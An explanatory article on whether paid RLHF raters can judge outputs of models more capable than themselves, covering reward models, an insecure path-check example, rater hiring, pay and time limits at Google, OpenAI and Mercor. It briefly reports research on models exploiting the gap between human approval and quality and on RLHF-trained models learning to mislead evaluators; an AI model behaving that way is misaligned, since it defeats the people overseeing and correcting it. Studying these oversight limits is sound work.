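# How competent production RLHF raters are compared with the models they rate

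## What does it mean for a rater to be less competent than the model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay contractors to judge the models' outputs and use the judgements as training data. Before these chatbots existed, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used RLHF to train simulated robots and Atari players from contractors' choices between pairs of clips one or two seconds long. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places the method today within "post-training", which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant and also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check.

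Production raters are people paid to rate outputs when a developer trains or evaluates a model for release. As models improve, a rater may know less about the subject of an answer than the model that wrote it. Whether that makes the rater less competent in a way that matters depends on what the rating task requires.

### From a prompt to a trained model

A user might ask for a Python function that returns the file at a given path but refuses any file outside a directory named /safedir. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues wrote this task for an experiment on programmers in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), and OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) includes it with a faulty answer from ChatGPT.

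The developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions, usually because it has trained on answers that people wrote. The model produces several answers to the prompt, which differ because it picks its words with some randomness. Suppose there are two. Answer A, from ChatGPT, converts the path to its full form and checks whether the resulting text starts with "/safedir". Answer B, invented for illustration, finds where the path really leads on the disk and checks that this location is inside /safedir. In a task called a comparison, a production rater sees both answers and says which is better.

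Answer A looks sensible but is insecure. A folder named /safedir_old begins with the same eight characters as /safedir, so its files pass the check. A symbolic link (a file that points to another location) inside /safedir can also lead anywhere on the machine.

Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so the comparisons go into a reward model, a second model that predicts how a rater would score an output. In the form that Christiano and colleagues used, simplified here to whole answers, the reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

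$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. With a one-point lead, the higher-scoring answer's chance is about 73%, and with a two-point lead it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

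*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using about 13,000 prompts for the example answers, 33,000 for the comparisons, and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning stage. The reinforcement learning stage used no new human labels, and the comparisons affected it only through the reward model.

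If a rater prefers Answer A because it is shorter and has tidier comments, the reward model takes in a small push towards insecure path checks. Christiano and colleagues did allow for mistakes. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the difference in scores. That covers a tired rater who clicks the wrong button. It does not cover a hundred raters who all fail to think of symbolic links, because their choices agree with one another and the reward model fits them as readily as it would fit good ones. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put the general point this way: the reward model learns from human approval, not from a true measure of quality, and the trained model can exploit the difference. (Whether judgements with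 such holes can still train a strong model is a separate matter.)

### Producing, choosing and finding the error

A person given the /safedir task could write the function, choose between Answer A and Answer B, or read Answer A and name its flaw. A person can have one of these abilities without the others, so evidence about one is often weak evidence about another.

Perry and colleagues measured how well people produce code for this same task. Their results cover 47 people, mostly university students, after excluding those who failed a screening question or quit. Of the 14 who worked without an AI assistant, four (29%) wrote a secure function, though one of those four functions could not open the files it was supposed to open. Of the 33 who had an assistant based on Codex, an OpenAI coding model of the time, four (12%) wrote a secure one. The participants knew that the exercises were about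 security. None of them was a production rater, the groups are tiny, and Codex is an old model. Still, the assistant often suggested code with the same flaw, a check of whether the path started with "/safedir". One participant asked for the function, received exactly that check and submitted it.

How hard it is to choose depends on the pair. If Answer B crashes, a rater who runs both will correctly pick A without ever noticing that A is insecure. If both run and the path check is the only difference that matters, the rater has to find the flaw or guess. Better models probably produce more of these harder pairs. OpenAI said in 2024 that ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming subtler as it became more accurate, and that this made the comparison task much harder for raters.

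*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) tested how often people find a planted error. Paid labelers wrote summaries that contained a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, and other labelers then listed every problem they could find, with no time limit. The second group found the flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when shown model-written criticisms. These labelers worked on a research project, so they don't count as production raters, and according to the paper, the summaries were not very hard to evaluate.

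The same study suggests that labelers give higher scores when they overlook errors. Unaided labelers found something to criticise in 54% of model-written summaries and gave an average score of 5.6 out of 7. Labelers who saw the model's criticisms found something to criticise in 78% and gave an average of 4.9. Some of the extra criticisms were nitpicks, so the 0.7-point drop overstates the effect of real errors by an unknown amount.

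Saunders and colleagues also measured all three abilities in models. They measured producing by the average quality of a single answer, choosing by the quality of the answer a model picked as the better of two, and finding the error by the quality of the answer picked when the choice depended on how severe the model's written criticisms were. Models did better at choosing than at producing, except on tasks they could not do at all. The order of choosing and finding the error varied by task. On summaries and a type of logic puzzle, models were better at telling that an answer was bad than at saying why, while on addition and a reading test the reverse was true. There is little reason to expect a more consistent order in people.

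A model's exam score measures how well it produces answers. If a model outscores a rater on a programming exam, it writes better code than the rater under exam conditions, but the rater may still be able to tell the model's good programs from its bad ones.

RLHF depends on people being able to recognise the right behaviour even when they can't demonstrate it. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks of this kind, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made an explicit assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the correct behaviour. "Easier" could mean that it takes less labour or fewer insights. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares this to the distinction between problems that a machine can solve quickly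 (P) and problems whose solutions it can verify quickly (NP).

Proponents of the assumption list several exceptions. Leike and colleagues name yes-or-no questions, where a bare "yes" gives the judge nothing to inspect. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce. Saunders and colleagues doubt that such remedies always exist. For example, judging a plan to solve climate change may require answers to economic questions that are no simpler than the plan. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) expected that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to reliably assess models' outputs.

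The /safedir function shows a more ordinary failure. A rater can check whether it works in seconds by running it on a normal file, which is easier than writing it. But checking whether it is secure is hardly easier than writing it securely, because both require thinking of the inputs an attacker might try.

The assumption that judging is easier than producing compares two tasks for the same rater. It does not imply that she can judge any author's work, however skilled the author, though people tend to infer this. A rater might find reviewing code much easier than writing it and still lack the skill to judge the code in front of her.

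### Which ratings call for competence

Unlike the examples so far, many ratings have no right answer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, offers a useful way to sort them by distinguishing three roles that a rater (he says "annotator") can play.

In the *extension* role, raters stand in for the system's designers, who lack the time to judge every case themselves. A good rating is the one the designers would have given, and they may overrule a rater freely. Coyne puts InstructGPT's raters in this role because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. In the *evidence* role, a rating gives the designers evidence about a fact or about what some community thinks. In the *authority* role, raters settle a question because they are a representative sample of the public, something like a small legislature, and the developer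 has agreed to be bound by them to some degree.

Coyne argues that many questions about whether an output is helpful or harmful are so open that answering them amounts to making a decision. This responds to the possible objection that developers nearly always ask raters these questions, which sound like requests for evidence and so give raters no authority. Coyne's argument seems right for "which do you prefer?" but much less so for "is this code secure?"

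Coyne discusses legitimacy and the design of the rating process. He does not compare raters with models, but his scheme is relevant to that comparison. The questions and roles in the table are his, and the last column is an inference from them.

| Question for the rater | Role | What being less competent than a model would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps mixed with evidence | Predicting the designers' taste less well than the model does |
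| Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about a community | Misjudging the community's view, which matters less if the raters are a fair sample of it |
| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority | Very little, provided the rater understands the question |
| Is this medication dosage correct? | Evidence about a fact | Failing to recognise a wrong dose |

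A competence gap does the most harm in the dosage row. The /safedir function belongs in that row too, because its security hole exists whether or not anybody sees it. The gap does the least harm where the developer wants the rater's own taste. If a rater is asked which of two poems she enjoys more, a model has no basis for correcting her, however well it scores on exams.

The extension role lies between these cases, and a developer who says its raters fill that role still faces the problem. Coyne notes that the designers may themselves want to track an objective standard, in which case they should pick raters for their ability to track it. OpenAI's researchers presumably wanted working code, so a rater standing in for them would need to know whether the code works.

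One click often has to serve several roles. Coyne points out that "helpfulness" breaks down into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and that InstructGPT's instruction to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" left raters to guess whose standard to apply. A rater who picks Answer A for its clear comments may be an excellent judge of comments, but the reward model receives only the preference for A, even though A also contains a security hole. How often this happens depends on what raters mostly judge. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify. If he is right, a good share of rating involves judgments where a competence gap matters least, and the gap is mainly a concern in code, medicine, law and other work where answers can contain errors.

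### How much each kind of evidence can show

Developers publish little about their raters, so most of the evidence is indirect. It comes in four grades, from strongest to weakest.

1. **Production raters and models tested on the same items.** McAleese and colleagues did this with OpenAI's own contractors and code containing known bugs. Such a test compares the right people with the right systems on error-finding itself, although the result holds only for the models of its date.
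2. **Other paid evaluators tested against known answers.** The planted-flaw experiment is of this kind, and so is the work of Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, who tested whether RLHF-trained models mislead real human evaluators. The known answers make a mistake unmistakable. The evaluators may differ from production raters in skill, pay, instructions and time.
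3. **Specialists' own test scores.** A doctor's score on questions that a model has also answered measures producing. It bears on judging only if people who cannot answer a question also cannot judge answers to it, which is what the assumption behind RLHF denies. Nor need the specialists in such a test have ever rated anything.
4. **Facts about hiring, time and agreement.** A degree requirement or a generous time allowance makes careful judgement more likely without showing that it took place. A very short allowance is more telling, since it can rule out a thorough check. Agreement is ambiguous, because two raters who both overlook the symbolic link agree perfectly.

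Most public information about production raters is of the weakest grade, beginning with who they are and how developers select them.

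## Who rates model outputs for the large developers?

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, on the basis of a screening test, to rate outputs for OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. That number comes from an internal document, and OpenAI did not announce it. Most public information about today's raters also comes from journalists, a trade union and job advertisements.

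### The pools that developers described themselves

OpenAI's 40 contractors wrote prompts and example answers, ranked the models' outputs, and sorted customers' prompts by type. About 46% of those prompts asked the model to generate text, 12% were open questions, and 11% asked for brainstorming. One sample prompt in OpenAI's paper asks for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach, befriends a seal, and returns home. A careful reader with no special training can judge that story, so OpenAI had little reason to hire doctors or lawyers for most of this work.

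Ouyang and colleagues also showed outputs to labelers who had produced none of the training data. These new labelers preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original 40 did, so the model had probably not just learned the original group's quirks. Both groups could still have overlooked the same problems.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's own raters. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Anthropic mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It did not focus on truthfulness, because it expected other techniques to train honesty better than human feedback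 alone.

Anthropic had not yet released a model to the public, so these crowdworkers were not strictly production raters. They also had an advantage over many production raters because they started the conversations themselves and could ask about subjects they knew, rather than having to judge responses to a stranger's prompt.

The same paper includes an early comparison of human and model writing. Anthropic hired professional writers to compose good assistant conversations, and crowdworkers preferred its model's responses to the writers' about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn that this result may not reflect performance on real tasks. The comparison also measures how well people write rather than how well they judge responses.

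### Google's generalists and super raters

More is publicly known about Google's raters than about any other developer's, largely because some of them tried to form a union. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarises a Bloomberg report from when Google's chatbot was called Bard. Thousands of outsourced workers reviewed Bard's answers, some for as little as $14 an hour. Bloomberg interviewed people at two of the contracting firms, Appen and Accenture.

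In 2023 Google also began using a more educated group of raters at GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that Ricardo Levario became one of the first 25 "super raters" on 1 May 2023. He had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade when a LinkedIn recruiter looking for teachers contacted him. By that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week, and it turned to staffing agencies when that was not enough. Super raters usually have a master's degree or a doctorate. GlobalLogic also employs generalist raters, who don't need an advanced degree.

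The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google’s AI bot* puts the number of third-party contractors at 90-odd and describes agency recruiters messaging anyone whose LinkedIn profile mentioned writing, editing or a humanities doctorate. One recruiter promised the newspaper's reporter a job with Google and pushed for a start within the week.

Many super raters were experts in literature, teaching or anthropology, but they also received questions on other subjects. Hayes Hightower Cooper, a former English teaching assistant at Vanderbilt University, worked on an answer about whether Rohit Sharma or Virat Kohli was the better cricketer. Another prompt was about the weaknesses of different petri dishes for growing black mould. He rated responses on grammar, clarity and sensitivity, among other things. A rater with a doctorate in English is a specialist when judging a response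 to a request for a sonnet, but a generalist when judging an answer about petri dishes.

Published figures for the size and pay of the GlobalLogic group differ. The headcount in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) comes from the union's complaint to the US labour board. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) summarises a Wired investigation, and *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army* (Tangermann) summarises one by the Guardian.

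| Source | People at GlobalLogic | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| The Christian Science Monitor | Teams grew from a dozen to a few hundred | About $41,000 a year for third-party contractors |
| Eidelson, February 2025 | About 1,800 | Not given |
| Fraizer, May 2025 | About 1,400 | Generalists from $16 an hour, super raters $20 or more |
| Goreja, September 2025 | Up to 2,000 super raters hired | Super raters $28 to $32 an hour if GlobalLogic employed them, $18 to $22 through subcontractors |
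| Tangermann | Thousands | $16 to $21 an hour |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in date and contract. GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of workers in early 2025, which would account for the drop from 1,800 to 1,400. The figure of 2,000 may count everyone GlobalLogic hired over two years. Fraizer reports that subcontracted workers made around two-thirds of their coworkers' wages after the agencies took their cut. Two-thirds of $28 to $32 is about $19 to $21, close to the subcontractors' range in Goreja's article. For full-time work, $41,000 a year is also about $20 an hour.

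A super rater's pay depended heavily on which company hired them. According to Wired, super raters on the higher and lower rates did the same work. Fraizer says GlobalLogic also paid super raters more than generalists for the same kind of work because of their degrees. A GlobalLogic rater's wage is therefore a poor guide to how hard the questions were or how well the rater could judge them.

GlobalLogic is only one of Google's suppliers. Shannon Wait, an organiser with the Alphabet Workers Union, told Fraizer that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. Google does not publish a number to compare with this estimate.

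### "Rate the parts of the prompt you understand"

Until late 2024, Google's guidelines told raters to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or maths. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, citing documents that TechCrunch had seen, reports that GlobalLogic passed on a new instruction that December: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were told instead to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the area. They could still skip a task if a large part of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

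Some raters objected in internal chats, according to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024). One had thought the point of skipping was to pass the task to someone better.

Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. It added that the change need not affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to judge only what they understood. (Google also says that the ratings measure its systems and do not directly alter them. Even so, these are production raters, since they evaluate a product that the public uses.)

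Google's defence has some merit. A rater who knows nothing about oncology can see that an answer about chemotherapy is badly organised. But a judgement about organisation can easily become a judgement about the whole answer. If the form asks for one overall score, a rater who cannot read Python may give the insecure /safedir function a higher score for its tidy comments.

The damage would be smaller if the form had separate ratings for style and correctness and Google used them separately. Coyne's main recommendation to developers is to split ratings into dimensions like this and treat each according to how good the raters' judgement of it is. The notes could also help if Google discards or discounts the ratings that carry them, but it has not said whether it does.

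The Guardian's reporting suggests that some raters judged more than presentation. Tangermann writes that raters with no special expertise had to verify the accuracy of answers about architecture, astrophysics and medicine. One rater, editing text about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, imagined a newly diagnosed patient searching for it. This is the most direct public evidence that production raters judge facts outside their competence. But it rests on workers' accounts, and it doesn't show how many such answers Google's raters handled or how often they got them wrong.

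### OpenAI's Project Lily

The OpenAI rater pool with the fullest public description reads real users' conversations. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes it based on internal instruction guides, Slack channels and the rating system itself. Hundreds of contractors work on the project.

A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real prompt, which can include a whole conversation with ChatGPT. Sometimes the screen also shows a summary of the user's previous requests. The contractor then writes a short account of what she believes the user wants. Finally, she critiques a set of ChatGPT's responses and rates them from one to seven, according to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. The written account presumably makes it possible to tell whether a low score came from a bad response or from a rater who misread the question.

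Under the instruction guide, an excellent response should be accurate as well as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". But Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* notes that in practice reviewers do not grade accuracy, except to flag obvious mistakes. They mark down flattery, a patronising tone, emojis, stock AI phrasing and claims to human experience. ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...".

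This is close to what Coyne calls the extension role, since the contractors apply OpenAI's own decisions about how ChatGPT should sound. A reviewer can recognise flattery in an answer about quantum mechanics without understanding the physics. Project Lily is therefore equally weak evidence that models have become more competent than their raters and that OpenAI's raters can catch factual errors. Tom's Hardware plausibly infers that at least one other team must check accuracy, but it has no details of who would be on it.

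A single reviewer in North America said the work pays more than $50 an hour, according to *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language summary by The Insider. The same article says Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers, organises the work through a recruiter called Crossing Hurdles. A reviewer called the job "very rote" and complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves.

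A person who checks whether ChatGPT sounds too friendly can earn more than twice as much as a person who checks medical guidance for Gemini. The two pay reports come from different years and different employers, so the gap isn't evidence of how either company values accuracy. But it does show that an hourly rate is a poor measure of the knowledge a task demands.

The figure of more than ten thousand contractors covers more work than Project Lily and may combine several projects. Some of the contractors review other contractors' work instead of rating models, so the figure is not a count of production raters. For that article, Cox interviewed three people working for OpenAI, two of whom had come through Mercor. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media, Cox's outlet, that it also uses human review to improve its models, but Cox's account of the confirmation gives no headcount or rate of pay.

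### The market for specialists

Mercor contracts biologists, software engineers and mathematicians with doctorates to label data for OpenAI, Google and others, according to Gazetteer SF. Its competitors include Surge AI and Scale AI, which runs a platform called Outlier.

Ben's Bites' *A profile of Mercor*, a one-line digest of a Financial Times article, reports that Mercor has about 30,000 experts and pays them roughly $2 million a day in total. Pay averages $95 an hour and reaches $375 for radiologists. At the average rate, $2 million covers about 21,000 hours a day, or some 40 minutes per expert, which suggests that most of them work only occasionally or for short stretches. A developer with access to a thousand physicians may therefore have fewer than that reading its model's answers in a given week.

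Some specialists write answers instead of rating the model's. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer difficult questions, each of which took about two hours. For one question, they had to compare ways to find and test variants in the DNA sequences that regulate genes, and make a recommendation for a laboratory with less than $50,000 to spend. OpenAI used the answers to help its models with similar questions from customers.

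Mercor also sells grading standards written by specialists. In its advertisement *Prompt Academy Fellowship*, which now directs applicants to a listing for data analysts, Mercor tells them that their expertise will "become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against". A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an output. A specialist can write one in an afternoon, and other people or models can then apply it to thousands of outputs. But it only catches errors the specialist anticipated. A rubric for the /safedir function that doesn't mention symbolic links would let Answer A through as easily as an inattentive rater would.

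Mercor still recruits people without a specialism. According to its *Generalist* listing, most contracts in this field have paid $40 to $70 an hour. The tasks include writing everyday questions with a right answer, grading whether a model's answer is correct and complete, and flagging places where the model is confidently wrong. However, the listing stays open whether or not a matching project is running.

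Large projects have paid much less. In November 2025 Mercor closed a project called Musen, which had involved thousands of workers at $21 an hour, and offered them places on another called Nova at $16. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) relates this from a Business Insider report. The $16 rate is less than half the minimum in the generalist advertisement. The work may have been different and rates may have risen since, but Mercor's workforce included thousands of people on roughly the same pay as Google's raters, which its advertisements did not show.

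To join Mercor's talent pool, a candidate has a 20-minute interview with an AI voice agent. According to Contrary Research's profile of the company, the agent goes through the candidate's résumé, asks follow-up questions and assesses technical depth, reasoning and communication. Candidates can retake the interview up to three times. A pass carries over to compatible roles, so a physician who has passed an assessment of diagnostic reasoning need not retake it for each new project.

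This procedure probably filters out people who falsely claim to have had a medical career. It is less clear whether it finds good raters, because a physician can reason well about a diagnosis in conversation and still miss a wrong dose in a fluent page of text. For some roles, Mercor adds a written exercise in which candidates analyse a model's response against a rubric. This is closer to the actual job, but Contrary Research reports no scores.

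### What a credential shows

Hiring experts is only useful if they get questions in their field, which does not always happen. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published by the Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them, conducted between April and July 2025. It quotes a worker with a PhD who was part of a drive to recruit experts in specific areas of biology. The worker said that, apart from one task, the biologists did the same work as everyone else, including people without a master's degree or a doctorate.

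That is one person's account, and the employer is not named. The survey's organisers found respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with grievances. Still, Fraizer's description of GlobalLogic, where super raters and generalists do the same kind of work, is consistent with this account. In another of the union's interviews, a former Outlier worker with expertise in business complained that a non-expert had marked down one of their responses.

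A company that pays extra for a biologist but doesn't use the biology may want the habits that come with the degree. Someone who has written a thesis has practice in reading closely, checking sources and explaining a judgement, and those skills help with almost any prompt. A developer might reasonably prefer an English PhD to a random applicant for the petri dish question, even though neither knows the answer.

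The biologist's less flattering explanation was that companies take advantage of people whose degrees are not viable in the job market. Other cases fit this explanation. Allison Harbin, who has a doctorate in English, told The Christian Science Monitor that poor adjunct pay and rising costs had driven her out of academia before she worked on Gemini. Futurism describes an Ivy League PhD graduate on food stamps who applied for a $55-an-hour Mercor project out of desperation. When many graduates need work, a vendor can staff a project with PhDs even if none of its tasks require one.

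The two explanations are compatible, and a degree is weaker evidence of competence than it seems. Raters with doctorates could be excellent at judging tone and structure but no better than generalists at catching a wrong dose. Low pay, in turn, can make raters seem less competent than they are. Harbin and her colleagues said they earned slightly above the minimum wage, and the median in the union's survey was $15 an hour, but a badly paid rater may be an expert on the subject of the prompt she is rating.

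### What developers do not publish

Coyne observes that developers' technical reports often explain only part of the reasoning behind choices such as how they select annotators, or leave it out altogether. The chain of vendors makes the facts harder to collect from outside. The 160 people in the union's survey worked for 28 different vendors, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity could say only that the workforce probably numbers in the tens of thousands. No large developer publishes the following about the raters of its current models:

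- how many people rate outputs, in which languages and with what qualifications;
- what the screening tests contain, and how many applicants fail them;
- how many of the specialists judge outputs, as opposed to writing answers and rubrics;
- what happens to a rating when the rater notes that the subject is outside her knowledge;
- how often a prompt that needs specialist knowledge reaches someone who has it.

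A developer could probably estimate the last of these from existing records. Its vendors know each rater's field, and a model could sort the prompts by subject, much as OpenAI's 40 contractors once did by hand.

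## How much time and checking does each rating get?

Even a rater who knows the subject needs time to check the answer. Developers rarely publish how long their raters take. One exception is OpenAI's study of code review (McAleese et al.), in which contractors took a median of 50 minutes per task. For ordinary rating work, the public figures come from leaked guidelines and from what workers have told journalists and a union.

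### Timers, averages and pay caps

A former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that tasks on certain projects expired after an hour, and anyone who hadn't finished was paid nothing. On another project, workers had two hours to provoke a model into bad behaviour, and if they failed, they weren't paid for that time. Limits like these give raters a strong reason to submit whatever they have when time is almost up.

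An average estimated time (AET) is the time a vendor allots for a task. A rater can take longer, but the vendor may hold it against her. One GlobalLogic contractor on Google projects said the AET was "the almighty driver", especially after the layoffs. Another remembered a manager saying in a meeting, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job".

Under a pay cap, a rater can keep working past the time limit but isn't paid for the extra time. A worker at Telus, another of Google's suppliers, described getting five minutes' pay to check each YouTube video, though a video could be three hours long. As the worker understood the system, ten minutes of work still earned five minutes' pay, so someone on $14 an hour would effectively earn $7 an hour for that task.

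An AET can be reasonable even if some tasks take three times as long, because quick tasks bring the average down. But if the vendor also stops paying at the AET, the rater isn't paid for the extra time she spends on slow tasks, so she earns the least per hour on the answers that most need checking.

Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported deadlines as short as three minutes for judging chatbot answers, based on documents from Google's contractors. This is the shortest limit on record. In September 2025 the Guardian reported that a GlobalLogic timer had dropped from 30 minutes to 15 for responses of about 500 words.

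Specialists have had similar experiences. In 2026 the Turkish news site Bianet interviewed a communications expert, identified as Victoria, who worked on a contract for a leading AI lab. Soon after she started, the client "dramatically slashed" the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Nieman Lab describes a more generous arrangement, in which an Outlier contractor rates real chat histories against a rubric, mostly in 30-minute blocks.

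| Date | Task | Time | What the limit does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Some audits of Bard's answers | As little as 3 minutes | Sets a deadline; penalty unclear | Alba |
| 2025 | GlobalLogic responses of about 500 words | 15 minutes, down from 30 | Runs as a timer; penalty unclear | The Guardian |
| 2025 | Fact-checking for Google through GlobalLogic | 5 minutes | Sets a handling time that the employer monitors closely | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
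| 2025 | Reading and grading an essay-length text on Outlier | 5 minutes on average | Sets an expected average | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| 2025 | Some other Outlier projects | 1 or 2 hours | Ends the task without pay | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| 2026 | Specialist tasks for an AI lab | Shortened; no figure given | Stops pay for late work | Bianet |
| Not given | Rating chat histories on Outlier | 30-minute blocks | Describes a working pattern, possibly not a limit | Nieman Lab |

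These figures don't establish a trend, because the tasks differ and several of the accounts come from one person. For example, they don't show that Google's raters generally had five times as long in 2025 as in 2023. Only the GlobalLogic timer and Victoria's contract show how the time for one kind of work changed, and in both cases it fell. This may partly reflect who talks to reporters, since raters who are given more time have less reason to complain.

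### What fits into the time

Three minutes is more than enough to rate some answers. Alba describes a response that was supposed to list words made from the letters k, e, g, a, o, g and w, but gave "wagon" and then "WOKE" 42 times. Any rater can reject this at a glance, though a hurried one might not notice that "wagon" is also wrong, because the letters don't include an n.

In its guidelines for Bard, Google also told raters scoring an answer for helpfulness to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search", adding, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". In one example, an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and Google classed the error as minor.

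That decision is fair for Michael Jackson, since a wrong film date matters little to someone asking who he was. But a rater has to find an error before judging it minor. Another example in the same instructions concerned evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A quick search might well turn up the usual dose, but perhaps not the reasons a particular patient should take less.

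Google had another task that made checking easier. According to Popular Science, raters received a question, Bard's response, a few target sentences and the sources for them. Google warned in its document that such sentences often misrepresented the source or added information that wasn't in it. A careful reader without medical training can quickly compare a sentence about lisinopril with its cited source, because the page is already on the screen. She will still miss an error in the source or a warning that the answer leaves out.

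Google told Bloomberg, which first published Alba's report, that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead, and that it had other ways to improve accuracy. Three minutes may be enough to judge tone alone, but a similar deadline is a problem when the answer is full of factual claims to check.

Suppose a rater has 15 minutes to compare two 500-word answers that contain 20 factual claims between them, and she reads 240 words a minute. Only the number of claims and the reading speed are illustrative. Reading both answers once takes a little over four minutes. That leaves just under 11 minutes, or about half a minute per claim, and she may also have to write an explanation of her choice in that time.

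The rater can confirm the year of a film in half a minute, but she needs longer to find a clinical guideline, locate the right passage and decide whether it applies. If a proper check takes two minutes, she has time for five of the 20 claims. If exactly one claim is false and she chooses at random which to check, she has a 25% chance of finding it. Under the old 30-minute limit, she could check 12 claims and would have a 60% chance. Under a five-minute limit, she would have 50 seconds left after reading, and under a three-minute limit she could not finish reading.

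Real raters choose which claims to check, rather than picking them at random as the estimate assumes. A physician knows to check the dose first, so she may need only one check where a generalist needs 20. Expertise therefore matters more when time is short, and a time limit that suits a specialist can be too short for an English PhD to do the same task. The estimate also assumes that raters must verify every claim, which is unnecessary if one answer is plainly worse for another reason.

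A short time limit can rule out a thorough check, but more time does not guarantee one. Saunders and colleagues' labelers had no time limit and, without help, still missed most of the planted flaws.

### The 2025 survey of US data workers

The accounts of AETs and expiring tasks come from the interviews for AWU-CWA and TechEquity's 2025 survey of 160 US data workers. In the survey, 69% of respondents had to meet AETs, and more than half of this group said the AETs were often too short for them to complete the task accurately. If all 160 people answered the question, at least 56 of them, or 35% of the sample, often found their AETs too short.

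More than 60% said they escalated or skipped tasks at least occasionally because the AET was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping a task is better than guessing and may show good judgement. But the task probably goes to someone else, so the longest and hardest answers may end up with the raters most willing to hurry.

The survey's most striking figure concerns training. AWU-CWA and TechEquity write that 87% of respondents regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training. This is everyone except the 13% who answered "never". It includes 37% who said "sometimes", which meant at least once a month. A further 26% said it happened several times a week and 20% several times a day, so for 46% it was a routine problem. (The published answers add up to 96%, and the authors don't explain the missing 4%.)

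None of these percentages is a reliable estimate for raters in general. The organisers tested the questionnaire on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. People chose whether to respond, and those angry about their AET had more reason to respond than those who rarely thought about it. The union also campaigns against these conditions, so its contacts were more likely than other workers to have grievances.

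Some bias could run the other way, because workers with nondisclosure agreements may have been afraid to answer. Nobody can calculate the net effect from the survey alone. For a random sample of 160, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way for a result near 50%. That margin covers only random sampling error, not the bias that arises when people choose whether to take part.

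Many respondents may also not be production RLHF raters. Their job titles include search quality rater, content writer and internet safety evaluator, as well as AI trainer and LLM evaluator. The Telus worker who reviewed long videos was checking whether they broke YouTube's rules, which is not RLHF. The published results on time pressure do not separate these jobs.

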